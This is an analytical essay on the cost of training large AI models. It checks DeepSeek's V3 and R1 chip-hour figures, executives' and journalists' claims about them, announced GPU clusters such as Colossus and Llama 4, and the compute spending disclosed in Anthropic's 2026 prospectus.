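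*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates V3's training requirements from theory. A common rule of thumb calls for 20 training tokens per parameter, which for V3 means 13.4 trillion, close to the reported 14.8 trillion. Applying the rule to all 671 billion parameters is debatable, since only 37 billion are active at a time. Using the rule, the paper's formulas predict 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's reported total. The predicted cost is only $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, because the paper assumes cheaper computing. The closer agreement on chip-hours is a good reason to quote them instead of dollars.

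The GPU-hours also allow a fair comparison with an American model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million with the 30.84 million that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, and judges V3's performance to be as good or better. At $2 an hour, the two runs cost $5.6 million and $62 million, a ratio of 11. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, which is also 11 times the 37 billion that V3 uses. V3's mixture-of-experts design can therefore account for nearly all of the gap, without hidden chips or a false count.

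### From the cost of a run to the cost of a company

The figure attracted little public attention until January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. By then reporters were misstating what the figure covered. The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman downplays impact of DeepSeek* gives $5.6 million as the cost of training R1, but the figure was for V3. Entrepreneur made the same mistake and also treated the training cost as a development cost, writing that R1 was "developed for under USD 6 million".

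The technology site BGR compared the $5.6 million with the "more than $100 million" that OpenAI spent on GPT-4. DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training run, while OpenAI's, as Altman gave it, better fits the whole development. GPT-4 cost at least 18 times as much on those figures, and still about 14 times as much on the $78 million rental estimate for its final run. The dates are a bigger problem, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 more than two years before DeepSeek trained V3, and the cost of reaching a given level of performance had fallen steeply in between.

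Academic writers made similar mistakes. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) assigns the 2.788 million hours to an updated V3 from March 2025 and compares its $5–6 million cost with about $100 million for GPT-4o. The $100 million appears to be the familiar figure for the older GPT-4.

Some readers interpreted the figure correctly at the time. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, called it a marginal cost, separate from the original cost of buying the chips, building a data center and hiring staff. In written testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, Gregory Allen warned that comparing DeepSeek's $5 million with the hundreds of millions that American firms need was not "apples-to-apples". He also told the committee, incorrectly, that the sum left out post-training, which accounts for only $10,000 of it.

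### The hardware behind the run

The largest figure in the dispute came from SemiAnalysis. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *DeepSeek Debates*, published on 31 January, that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including some 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded it. The team put the purchase price of the servers at about $1.6 billion and their operating cost at $944 million. They also made a more cautious claim, saying they were "confident" that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

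This estimate and DeepSeek's own figure can both be true. The V3 run used 4% of such a fleet for about two months, and its 2.788 million GPU hours are 0.6% of what 50,000 chips supply in a year. Patel and colleagues compared quoting the $6 million to calling one line of a product's bill of materials the cost of the product. Treating the whole fleet as the cost of V3 is the opposite mistake, because High-Flyer and DeepSeek also used those chips for trading, serving customers and other research. Windows Central's *Sam Altman calls DeepSeek AI "impressive"* (2025) mentions the $1.6 billion alongside suggestions that the cheap model "might be a ruse".

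The fleet estimate is much weaker evidence than the chip-hours, because outsiders can't check it with arithmetic. Amodei's essay doesn't corroborate it. He cites the same figure of 50,000 chips, warns that nobody can be certain of it, and credits SemiAnalysis for the mix of chip types. He values the chips at about $1 billion, so even people who agreed on the count differed by $600 million on the price. He also corrects his earlier statement to interviewers that all 50,000 were H100s.

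### R1's $294,000

DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 when it released the model. Patel and colleagues thought the company left the figure out deliberately, because disclosing the amount of computing would show that it had more chips than its story suggested. Amodei guessed that producing R1 from V3 "was probably very cheap".

The figure came out in September 2025, with a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in the journal *Nature*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that R1 cost the equivalent of $294,000 to train, on top of roughly $6 million for the model it was built on. Together they come to $5.87 million. HyperAI Super Neural's *DeepSeek-R1 Costs $294K to Train, Hits Nature Cover* says training took about 198 hours for R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and about 80 hours for R1, on 648 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost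 $360,000. The 648 is probably a misprint, because 512 chips, or 64 servers of eight, would cost $285,000, which is much closer to the reported figure.

The published figure supports Amodei's guess, at least for the training runs themselves. It is also consistent with the $0.53 million that MiniMax reported for the reinforcement learning of its M1 model. It is weaker evidence against the suspicion of hidden computing, since failed attempts could have used many more hours than the successful runs.

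News reports soon took the $294,000 out of context, as they had the $5.6 million. CTV News carried a report that called it "much lower than figures reported for U.S. rivals". Those rivals' figures cover training a model from scratch, while the $294,000 covers a short final stage of training on an existing model.

### What the rivals disputed

Amodei's essay, published on 29 January 2025, is the only reply from a rival that deals with the figure in detail. He wrote of the $6 million, "I am taking it at face value, and not doubting this part of it". He objected to the comparison with American costs, and to confusing the cost of training one model with the cost of all of a company's research.

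Amodei then argued that V3 was no cheaper than expected. He estimated that the cost of a given level of performance falls by a factor of about four each year, so a model equal to Claude 3.5 Sonnet should by then have cost three or four times less. He also judged V3 to be worse than the American models, by a margin equivalent to a factor of about two in training cost. Taking both factors together, he called a model about eight times cheaper "totally normal". Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which is consistent with his statement that Sonnet cost a few tens of millions. But the yearly decline and the gap in quality are his own estimates, and nobody else can complete the calculation without Sonnet's exact cost.

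Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Bloomberg Television in Paris on 10 February that DeepSeek "seems to have only reported the cost of the final training round", a fraction of the total (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek's cost claims are 'exaggerated'*). This is correct, but DeepSeek had already disclosed the exclusion in December. Sun and Mackenzie apply his phrase "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" to the idea that DeepSeek had developed its system for under $6 million, but in the fuller sentence that BGR quotes, he said it of "a lot of the claims".

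Hassabis went further with Google's staff. He told them the reported cost was likely "only a tiny fraction" of the total and that DeepSeek had probably used more hardware than it disclosed, according to NBC Philadelphia's *Google AI chief tells employees company has 'all the ingredients'*, which relies on a recording of a meeting that month. The size of the fraction depends on which total he meant. The final run would be about 45% of the computing for V3 if Cottier and colleagues' median allowance for experiments applies, or 10% to 25% of research computing if DeepSeek resembled the companies that Denain and Wu studied. It would be 0.3% of SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion figure. Hassabis also told Bloomberg that Google's Gemini was more efficient than DeepSeek's model, adding "We just don't talk about it very much". He gave no hours or dollars for Gemini, so the claim can't be tested.

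On 27 January, Altman called R1 impressive, "particularly around what they're able to deliver for the price", which could equally refer to the price of using the model or the cost of making it. Three days later, at an event in Washington, he said that DeepSeek had done "a couple of really nice things, but on the whole, that is wildly overstated". The Hill took "that" to mean the significance of the model. He argued that OpenAI had reached the same level of capability "quite some time ago" and that the cost of being "at the very edge" goes up, but he did not dispute the $5.6 million or what it covered. Both claims are compatible with V3 having been cheap to train, because catching up can become cheaper while leading becomes more expensive. He was also speaking to people who could direct money. BNN Bloomberg (2025) describes a closed-door briefing for officials from Congress and the White House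 on the need to keep investing in infrastructure.

Altman later told Bloomberg that he didn't think DeepSeek had "figured out something way more efficient than we figured out". Like Hassabis in his remark about Gemini, Altman made a claim about his own company's costs without giving a figure.

On 27 January, Musk posted one word, "Obviously", in response to another sceptic's comments about DeepSeek (Fortune, 2025). He was the only one of the four executives to cast doubt on DeepSeek's account without saying which part he thought was wrong.

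### Altman's $10 million

DeepSeek's figure also revived a remark Altman made in India in June 2023. According to Analytics Drift's *Sam Altman Says His Remarks About Possibility of Indian Model Like ChatGPT*, he was answering a question from Rajan Anandan, a former head of Google in India, at an Economic Times event in Delhi. Anandan asked whether three very clever Indian engineers with $10 million, rather than $100 million, could build "something truly substantial". Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman said startups with only $10 million were 'totally hopeless'* (2025) quotes Altman as replying that "it's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models". He added, "You shouldn't try, and it's your job to try anyway".

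The questioner supplied the number, as with the $100 million for GPT-4, and Altman never named a minimum cost for a frontier model. Later accounts distorted his answer in another way. Wadhwa and Gupta (2023), in *Silicon Valley's elites can't be trusted with the future of AI*, wrote that he had told an Indian audience the country was not capable of building a ChatGPT, and wrongly dated the event to January.

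Altman returned to the subject in India on 5 February 2025, a week after critics had begun circulating the old clip. The Indian news site Storyboard18 quotes him as saying that the remark was perhaps "taken out of context" and belonged to a specific time. He still thought "to stay on frontier of pre-trained models, is expensive", but he now described small models and reasoning models as "doable". At a summit in India in February 2026, he praised the country's progress in AI, specifically its leadership, infrastructure and adoption of the technology. Business Today (2026) presented the speech as a notable shift from 2023, but the praise has little bearing on what a training run costs.

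Whether DeepSeek proved Altman wrong depends on which of its costs one compares with the $10 million.

| What is counted for V3 | Cost | Under $10 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, amortized hardware and electricity, on chips about a year old | About $3 million | Yes |
| Final run, rental | $5.6 million | Yes |
| The same, plus R1's additional training | $5.9 million | Yes |
| Final run and experiments, rental, before salaries | $12 million (range $7–22 million) | Probably not |
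| All research computing, if the final run was 10% to 25% of it | $22–56 million | No |
| Purchase of the 2,048 chips at $40,000 each | $82 million | No |
| Servers shared with High-Flyer, by SemiAnalysis's estimate | $1.6 billion | No |

In Altman's favour, Anandan was asking about a startup's entire budget, which has to cover salaries, experiments and failures as well as the final run. DeepSeek could have stayed within $10 million only if experiments added less than 80% to the cost of the run and its researchers were unpaid. It employed about 150 people and grew out of a fund that had bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying "Money has never been the problem for us". The timing also favours Altman, because if costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei estimates, a model as good as V3 would have needed a final run of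 about $45 million in June 2023.

The critics can reply that "totally hopeless" was a forecast about competition, and that the forecast was poor. Eighteen months later, DeepSeek, a company far smaller than OpenAI, had a model that matched GPT-4o in DeepSeek's own tests, and the run that produced it cost little more than half of Anandan's budget. Learning how to do this was the expensive part, but DeepSeek then published its methods and the model, so the next team did not have to pay for that part again. OpenAI has since shown that a final run can be cheap. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, which comes to $4.2 million at $2 an hour.

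Altman was right about the budget in Anandan's question, and the people who mocked him in January 2025 were comparing a company's total funds with the cost of renting chips for one training run. His answer was weaker on what Anandan had asked for, which was something substantial but not necessarily a rival to OpenAI. A team can now start from a published model. The developers of SEA-LION, a version of Meta's Llama adapted to Southeast Asian languages, used about 76,000 chip-hours to continue training a 70-billion-parameter model. At $2 an hour, that is roughly $150,000, so $10 million would pay for more than sixty such runs.

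## Chip counts and spending plans announced in place of a run's cost

DeepSeek published its chip-hours and an assumed price, so anyone can redo the calculation. Musk and Zuckerberg have seldom given either. Apart from Zuckerberg's remark about Llama 3, they have mostly announced how many chips their companies have or want, how much more computing the next model will take, and how much a company has to spend each year to keep up. Estimates of a model's cost based on these numbers can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

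### The announcements

In January 2024, Musk wrote on X that $500 million was "only equivalent to a 10k H100 system from Nvidia", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Compares Staying Competitive In AI Space*. That is $50,000 per chip, including the rest of the system. He said that being competitive in AI cost at least several billion dollars a year. Three months later, in a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced, he wrote that Tesla would spend around $10 billion that year on training and inference, and that any company not spending at this level "cannot compete".

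Musk was more specific about xAI's models. In an interview that spring, he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that training Grok 2 took about 20,000 H100s and that Grok 3 and later models would need 100,000, Data Center Dynamics reported. xAI was then looking to raise $3 billion, so it fell well short of the standard in his Tesla post. On 22 July he announced that a new cluster in Memphis had begun training its first model with 100,000 H100s, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk promises "world's most powerful AI by every metric by December"* (2024). On 2 September he wrote that the team had brought this cluster, Colossus, online that weekend and would double it to 200,000 chips within months (Fortune, 2024). After the first stage of Grok 3's training ended, he said it had taken "10X more compute than Grok 2", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that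 Grok 3 is coming soon*.

In an Instagram post quoted in TechPowerUp's *Meta Will Acquire 350,000 H100 GPUs* (2024), Zuckerberg said that Meta was training Llama 3 and would have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, or almost 600,000 "H100s equivalents" with its other GPUs. An H100-equivalent is a unit that converts other chips into H100s by their computing power. At the end of July 2024, he told investors that Llama 4 would likely need "almost 10x more" compute than Llama 3, according to Goldman's *Meta's AI spending spree is just fine with Wall Street* (2024). In October, he said that Meta was training the Llama 4 models on a cluster "bigger than 100k H100s", according to Meta's published transcript (2024).

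Goldman's article soon mixed up Zuckerberg's two totals. It mentions "a reported 600,000 Nvidia GPUs" at roughly $30,000 each, which would come to $18 billion. But the 600,000 was a measure of computing power that included 350,000 H100s, which would come to $10.5 billion at that price.

### What 100,000 chips could cost

Both men gave the figure of 100,000 H100s in 2024, so it makes a good test case. To estimate a run's cost from it, an outsider also needs to know how long the run lasted, how much of the cluster it used and how much each chip cost per hour. The table starts with a run that uses the whole cluster for 90 days at $2 per chip-hour, then changes one assumption at a time.

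| Assumption | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cluster, 90 days, $2 an hour | 216 million | $432 million |
| 50 days instead of 90 | 120 million | $240 million |
| 150 days instead of 90 | 360 million | $720 million |
| 32,000 of the chips instead of all | 69 million | $138 million |
| $1.50 an hour instead of $2 | 216 million | $324 million |
| $3 an hour instead of $2 | 216 million | $648 million |
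| All the low values together | 38 million | $58 million |
| All the high values together | 360 million | $1.08 billion |

The highest result is almost nineteen times the lowest, yet every row is consistent with the statement that a company trained a model on a cluster of 100,000 H100s. At Musk's figure of $50,000 per chip, the cluster would cost $5 billion to buy in every case.

The table omits utilization because a company pays the same for a chip-hour however well it uses the chip, but utilization affects how much training the money buys. At 15% to 35% utilization, the range that Denain and Wu consider likely, the 90-day run performs between 1.2 × 10^26 and 2.7 × 10^26 operations. When an executive announces a compute multiple instead of a chip count, low utilization raises the cost of reaching the announced total.

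Musk's 10x figure for Grok 3 also can't be converted to dollars without knowing what Grok 2 cost to train. Even Grok 2's chip count is uncertain, since Fortune later put it at about 15,000 rather than 20,000. Going from 20,000 chips to 100,000 is a fivefold increase, so if Musk's count and his multiple are both right, Grok 3's run must have lasted about twice as long as Grok 2's or used its chips more efficiently.

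### Llama 4 and the tenfold increase

Meta later published enough about Llama 4 to test what Zuckerberg had told investors. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes three models. The company released two of them, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025, and said that it was still training the largest, Behemoth. Behemoth uses 288 billion parameters for each token, and the training data came to more than 30 trillion tokens. The usual six operations per parameter per token give:

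6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Behemoth's training compute is about 1.4 times the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used for Llama 3.1 405B. To reach the ten times that Zuckerberg forecast, it would have needed about 220 trillion tokens. He may have been comparing Llama 4 with an older and smaller Llama 3. Behemoth has about four times the active parameters of the 70-billion-parameter version and was trained on about twice the data, so it used about eight times the compute. But he made the forecast about a week after Meta released the 405B model, and his listeners would naturally have taken that model as the baseline.

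The cluster also had many more chips than the run used. Meta used 32,000 GPUs for Behemoth's pre-training and reported that each performed 3.9 × 10^14 operations per second. At that speed, the run needs about 37 million chip-hours, or 48 days, and costs $74 million at $2 per chip-hour. Zuckerberg's October remark could still be true, because a company can run several jobs on a large cluster at once and he was speaking of the Llama 4 models together.

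The released models cost even less. *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, a Microsoft catalogue page that carries details from Meta's model card, lists 5.0 million H100-hours for Scout and 2.38 million for Maverick. Renting the chips for that long would cost about $15 million, less than a fifth of the cost of the Llama 3.1 family at the same hourly price. Part of Behemoth's cost arguably belongs to Maverick, which Meta trained partly on Behemoth's outputs. Even with all of Behemoth's cost included, the three models total about 44 million chip-hours and $89 million.

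An analyst who trusted Zuckerberg's forecast in 2024 would have multiplied the 405B's $62 million by ten and expected a run costing more than $600 million. Meta never released Behemoth, and any training after April 2025 would add to its total, but nothing Meta has published comes close to that sum. Zuckerberg did say "likely", and he offered the forecast as a planning assumption to explain why Meta was building so much capacity. Meta could change the model without changing the building plan.

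*Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, shows how easily the size of a company's cluster gets reported as the number of chips used in a training run. It says Grok 3 was trained on 200,000 H100s, "double the number Meta used to train Llama 4". That implies Meta used 100,000, but it used about a third of that for Llama 4 Behemoth. The 200,000 figure is also doubtful, because Musk had announced the end of Grok 3's pre-training before xAI had that many chips.

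### The $490 million estimate for Grok 4

xAI has not published a cost for Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. The figure in circulation comes from Epoch AI, which estimates that training the model took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It also used about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

Epoch AI estimated the cost in two ways. The first multiplies 246 million chip-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour. The second is the amortized method, with electricity at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Both give $490 million, but their agreement is only limited support for the estimate because they use the same chip-hour figure.

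The estimate of those hours relies largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as "often vague". The researchers started from what they knew of Grok 3's training and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled it up. In its announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), xAI said that it used its 200,000-GPU cluster, that it ran reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", and that the run used over ten times more compute "than had been used previously". The last phrase does not identify the earlier run. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, took the comparison to be with the reinforcement learning for Grok 3, which used much less compute than Grok 3's training as a whole.

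"Pretraining scale" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to GPU-hours or to the number of operations. R&D World reported that Grok 3 took around 200 million GPU-hours. If Grok 4 started from a pre-training run of that size and reinforcement learning took the same number of hours, the total would be 400 million hours, or $800 million at $2 an hour. If xAI meant the same number of operations, the cost would be higher, because chips achieve lower utilization in reinforcement learning. At 30% utilization for pre-training and 10% for reinforcement learning, the second stage would take three times as many hours as the first, for a total of 800 million hours and $1.6 billion.

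The size of the cluster makes the $1.6 billion reading very unlikely, but $800 million is possible. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a dated record of the Memphis site, puts its capacity at 200,000 H100-equivalents from 17 February 2025. Between then and Grok 4's release on 9 July, the site could have supplied at most about 680 million hours. The $1.6 billion reading requires 600 million hours of reinforcement learning, which would have taken almost the whole site for almost the whole period and left very little for research or for users of Grok. The 200 million hours in the $800 million reading would have taken the whole site 42 days.

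Epoch AI's separate figure of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 also shows how uncertain the inputs are. To do that much work in 246 million GPU-hours, H100s would have to run at 57% of their 16-bit peak, which is above the usual range, or at a more ordinary 29% of their 8-bit peak. The $490 million is a reasonable central guess, but it depends on Epoch AI's interpretation of xAI's publicity, so an analyst cannot use it to test whether that publicity was accurate.

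### Budgets for whole companies

A yearly budget is an even less direct measure of a run's cost. Tesla's $10 billion covered training and inference, and Musk said the inference would be mainly in its cars. Meta expected capital expenditure of $37 billion to $40 billion in 2024. The final runs of all three Llama 3.1 models, at $79 million to $118 million in rent, amount to 0.2% to 0.3% of that.

Most of the rest had other uses. Meta uses many of its chips for recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside estimates that these systems and frontier AI each took about half of Meta's computing in mid-2025. Meta will also use the chips and buildings for later models.

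Altman has used the largest number. At a dinner with reporters in August 2025, he said that OpenAI would soon be spending "trillions of dollars" on building data centers, but he named no year or exact amount (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*). He also said that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the chips to offer them to users, so the shortage he described was in capacity for serving models, not training them.

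Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later gave a more usable figure when he testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. At that rate, spending $1 trillion would take twenty years. Epoch AI expects capital expenditure on AI across the whole industry to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, so $2 trillion, the least that "trillions" can mean, would be about two years of the industry's spending.

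Even the $50 billion is mostly not for final training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and inference. If that split held in 2026, and final runs took the 10% to 25% of research computing that Denain and Wu found elsewhere, the final runs for all the models OpenAI trained that year would cost a total of $2.5 billion to $6.3 billion.

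### What outsiders can see

Chip counts and building plans are easier to check than a dollar figure because a large data center is hard to hide. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the building needs cooling equipment in proportion to its power use, and most of that equipment sits on the roof or in the yard. Analysts can count the cooling units in satellite images and estimate how much power the site could use. Gas turbines and substations provide a second estimate, and permits provide a third. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as independent verification because researchers cannot rely on company publications alone.

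At the first Colossus site, this evidence mostly supports Musk. Epoch AI dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024 and the full 100,000 chips to 2 September, 131 days later, while Musk had said 122 days. His July announcement was premature, though, since Epoch AI estimates that the site had only about 25,000 chips on 11 August. Epoch AI also values the site with 100,000 H100s at $5.3 billion, close to the $5 billion implied by Musk's price of $50,000 per chip. Some of Epoch AI's later chip counts come from Musk himself, but Anthropic is now a better source. It agreed in May 2026 to rent the whole site and gave its size as more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts, roughly in line with the 230,000 GPUs in earlier reports.

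Outside analysts corrected Musk's claims about the second site, Colossus 2. In January 2026, Musk announced it as the first gigawatt-scale training cluster and said that it would reach 1.5 gigawatts by April, according to Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*. Within days, Tom's Hardware reported that a satellite image published by Epoch AI showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* has since provided a fuller timeline, measured in IT power, the electricity that reaches the computing equipment.

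| Date | Musk's claim | IT power, Epoch AI | Capital cost, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 1 gigawatt | 239 megawatts | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | 1.5 gigawatts (forecast) | 490 megawatts | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | | 946 megawatts | $35.8 billion |
| February 2027 (projected) | | 1,531 megawatts | $58.0 billion |

Musk's figure of one gigawatt was about four times too high in January. Cooling does not explain the gap, because a typical allowance of 20% raises the 239 megawatts only to about 290. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, later described the first cluster in its prospectus as approximately 210 megawatts of "compute power", much closer to the outsiders' figure than to Musk's. But the site came near a gigawatt five months later, so he had described a real plan as if it were already complete. If Epoch AI's projection holds, the site will reach 1.5 gigawatts about ten months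 later than he said.

Power figures, like dollar figures, depend on what one counts. Cleanview, which tracks power projects, counted about 59 turbines supplying Colossus 2 in mid-May 2026, with a capacity of some 1.3 gigawatts. The installed computing still lagged behind that capacity, so someone looking only at the power plant would have called it a gigawatt site too early. Chips can also lag behind buildings. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the data center to be ready soon but noted that xAI still had to raise the capital for the GPUs.

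The pictures support Epoch AI's estimate of $35.8 billion for the purchase price of Colossus 2, and they put an upper limit on the chip-hours a run there could have used. They cannot show which jobs the chips are doing. This matters a great deal for Meta. Zuckerberg promised its frontier lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, "industry-leading levels of compute". Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented. But Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the lab itself used about 1 million (range 0.6 to 1.6 million), compared with 1.7 million for OpenAI. The lab was probably not the leader that year, though the range is wide because outsiders can only guess how Meta divides its chips.

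At the end of 2025, a count of the chips in Musk's Memphis clusters was a fair guide to what xAI had for its own models. Since then, Anthropic has taken over Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for as much as $15 billion a year. Any chip count that Musk announces for the two sites now includes hardware that Anthropic uses to train and run Claude.

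## Company accounts and stock market prospectuses

SpaceX disclosed Anthropic's rent for the Memphis clusters in the prospectus for its June 2026 share sale. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors' analysis of Anthropic based on other companies' filings, reports that the rent is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the figures to Techopedia, which put the total at nearly $45 billion over three years.

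Financial accounts for several other AI developers have become available since the start of 2026. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January. Anthropic filed a prospectus in October, and journalists obtained OpenAI's accounts for 2025. These documents give total spending for a quarter or a year rather than the cost of a single model, but the cost an executive claims for a model should not exceed the company's total spending over the same period.

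### What the documents contain

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. Most of the form is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, risks and finances. The income statement shows revenue and costs over a period, the balance sheet shows what the company owns and owes on a certain date, and the notes explain the accounting choices behind both.

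An outside auditor examines the annual figures, but the quarterly ones are often unaudited. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the third-quarter results Anthropic added in November were unaudited. The auditor's account of which items were hardest to check does not appear until the company's first annual report.

SEC staff read draft filings and ask questions about them, such as whether SpaceX had considered filing the Anthropic agreement as a material contract. But the regulator does not vouch for the numbers. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Anthropic's third amendment, *S-1/A-3*, still describes the information as incomplete and subject to change. Even so, a company is legally liable for what it files,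 which makes these figures more trustworthy than a remark in an interview.

Accountants sort costs by period and by purpose, neither of which matches a training run. They record the rent for a chip in the quarter in which the company used it, and assign it to cost of revenue (the cost of delivering what customers paid for), research and development, marketing or administration. A run that lasts from November to February falls into two financial years. The same cluster may also run experiments and answer customers' requests, and the company doesn't have to publish a separate figure for each model. American rules generally treat research as an expense when it happens, so a finished model doesn't appear on the balance sheet at its training cost, the way a factory would appear at its construction cost.

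### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic's "compute and infrastructure expense" rose from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that $5.6 billion of this came in the second quarter. The November amendment added $9.863 billion for the third quarter, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, which takes the figure from the filing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* compares this "nearly $10 billion" with $433 million for all of 2023.

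According to the filing, Anthropic spent $4.381 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2025 and had revenue of $2.04 billion in the fourth quarter. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts that quarter's revenue per dollar of compute at 69 cents in one place and 67 cents in another. Compute therefore cost about $3 billion in the quarter and $7.3 billion to $7.4 billion in the year. Steady growth between the 2023 and 2025 totals would imply about $1.8 billion for 2024, but this is only an interpolation.

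The quarterly figures can be reconstructed in the same way. For the start of 2025, the table uses a compute cost of $2.51 per dollar of revenue, from Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter article on the filing.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $2.51 |
| April–June 2025 | $0.79 billion | $1.39 billion | $1.77 |
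| July–September 2025 | $1.38 billion | $2.05 billion | $1.48 |
| October–December 2025 | $2.04 billion | about $3.0 billion | about $1.45 |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.4 billion | $0.72 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $0.58 |

Higher prices explain part of the jump in the last row. Anthropic told investors that $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute came under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. That is about half of the quarter's compute bill, so the 78% increase over the previous quarter overstates the growth in chip-hours. Two identical training runs at the company in the same quarter could also have quite different costs, depending on which contracts supplied their chips.

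#### Training and serving

The compute line covers both training models and serving customers. The income statement partly separates the two. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, cost of revenue was $2.4 billion and research and development was $9.7 billion. The $2.4 billion is about 15% of revenue, which is consistent with the margin in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

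Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as spending on computing and infrastructure, but it is larger than Anthropic's entire compute bill for the same six months, so it must include other costs, most obviously researchers' pay.

Subtracting the cost of revenue from the compute bill gives a better estimate. If all $2.4 billion of the cost of revenue was computing, the other $6.5 billion of the compute bill went elsewhere, presumably mostly to research. The $6.5 billion would be higher if the cost of revenue included any support staff or payment fees. But some of that amount may have paid for running models for users, for instance if Anthropic counts the computing for free users as marketing.

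The same subtraction for the first half of 2025 leaves about $1.3 billion. Spending on computing outside the cost of revenue grew about fivefold in a year, while the cost of revenue rose by 135%. Anthropic's compute cost per dollar of revenue fell because sales grew rapidly, so the fall does not show that the company was economising on research.

#### Figures that do not measure a year's spending

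Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but its total operating costs were about $17 billion. Most of the loss arose because Anthropic's valuation rose, which increased the value of notes that investors can convert into shares. Under accounting rules, Anthropic must record that increase as a loss, although no money leaves the company.

Spending commitments are also easy to misread. Within days of the October filing, Forlini put Anthropic's future spending on compute at $542 billion to $567 billion, Tully at $630 billion, Kahn at up to $750 billion and Parekh at about $800 billion. All four used the same document but separated cloud contracts, chip leases and deals that start later in different ways. The November amendment gave a total of $895.4 billion. According to Sacra, only $69.8 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and some payments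 run to 2045. Much of this money will pay for serving customers, and much of the rest will pay for models that nobody has designed yet.

SpaceX's figure is also out of date. By October, the deals Anthropic had signed with the company since May covered up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, well over twice the amount in SpaceX's prospectus. The deals also make it harder to estimate the cost of Musk's Grok models from SpaceX's total AI spending, because part of that spending now goes to data center capacity that SpaceX rents to a competitor.

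### How good were the press reports?

Before the filing, the public knew Anthropic's spending only from leaks. Epoch AI counts $4.1 billion as the company's research computing for 2025, a figure that the news site The Information reported that December as spending on training. Epoch AI derived the $2.7 billion for inference from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue.

The leaked figures can now be checked against the S-1. Revenue was $4.585 billion, within 2% of the reported figure. The two compute figures add up to $6.8 billion, about 8% less than the $7.3 billion to $7.4 billion derived from the filing. That is a good result for numbers taken from the company's "optimistic" projections before the year had ended. The comparison doesn't confirm the split between training and inference, which Epoch AI had to infer, though the first-half figures for 2025 point to a similar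 division.

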